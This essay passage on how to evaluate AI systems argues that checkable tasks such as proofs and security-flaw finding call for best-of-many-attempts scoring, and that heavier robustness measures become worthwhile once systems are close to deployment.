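Some contests are right to measure only capability. If anyone can check an answer, it doesn't matter how many attempts failed. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the proof would be just as good if a thousand earlier attempts had gone nowhere. A system with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 300 independent attempts with a probability of

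1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Finding security flaws is similar, since an input that crashes a program proves that the flaw exists. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone break into a network should look at its best result rather than its average, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Capability contests are also cheaper to run and easier to enter, and they make sense early on, when nobody knows whether a task is possible. Hidden variations, separate harm scores and ten repetitions would have added almost nothing to the 2004 desert race, where no vehicle reached mile eight. These measures become worth the expense once several entrants can finish, and especially once somebody proposes to use the winning system.
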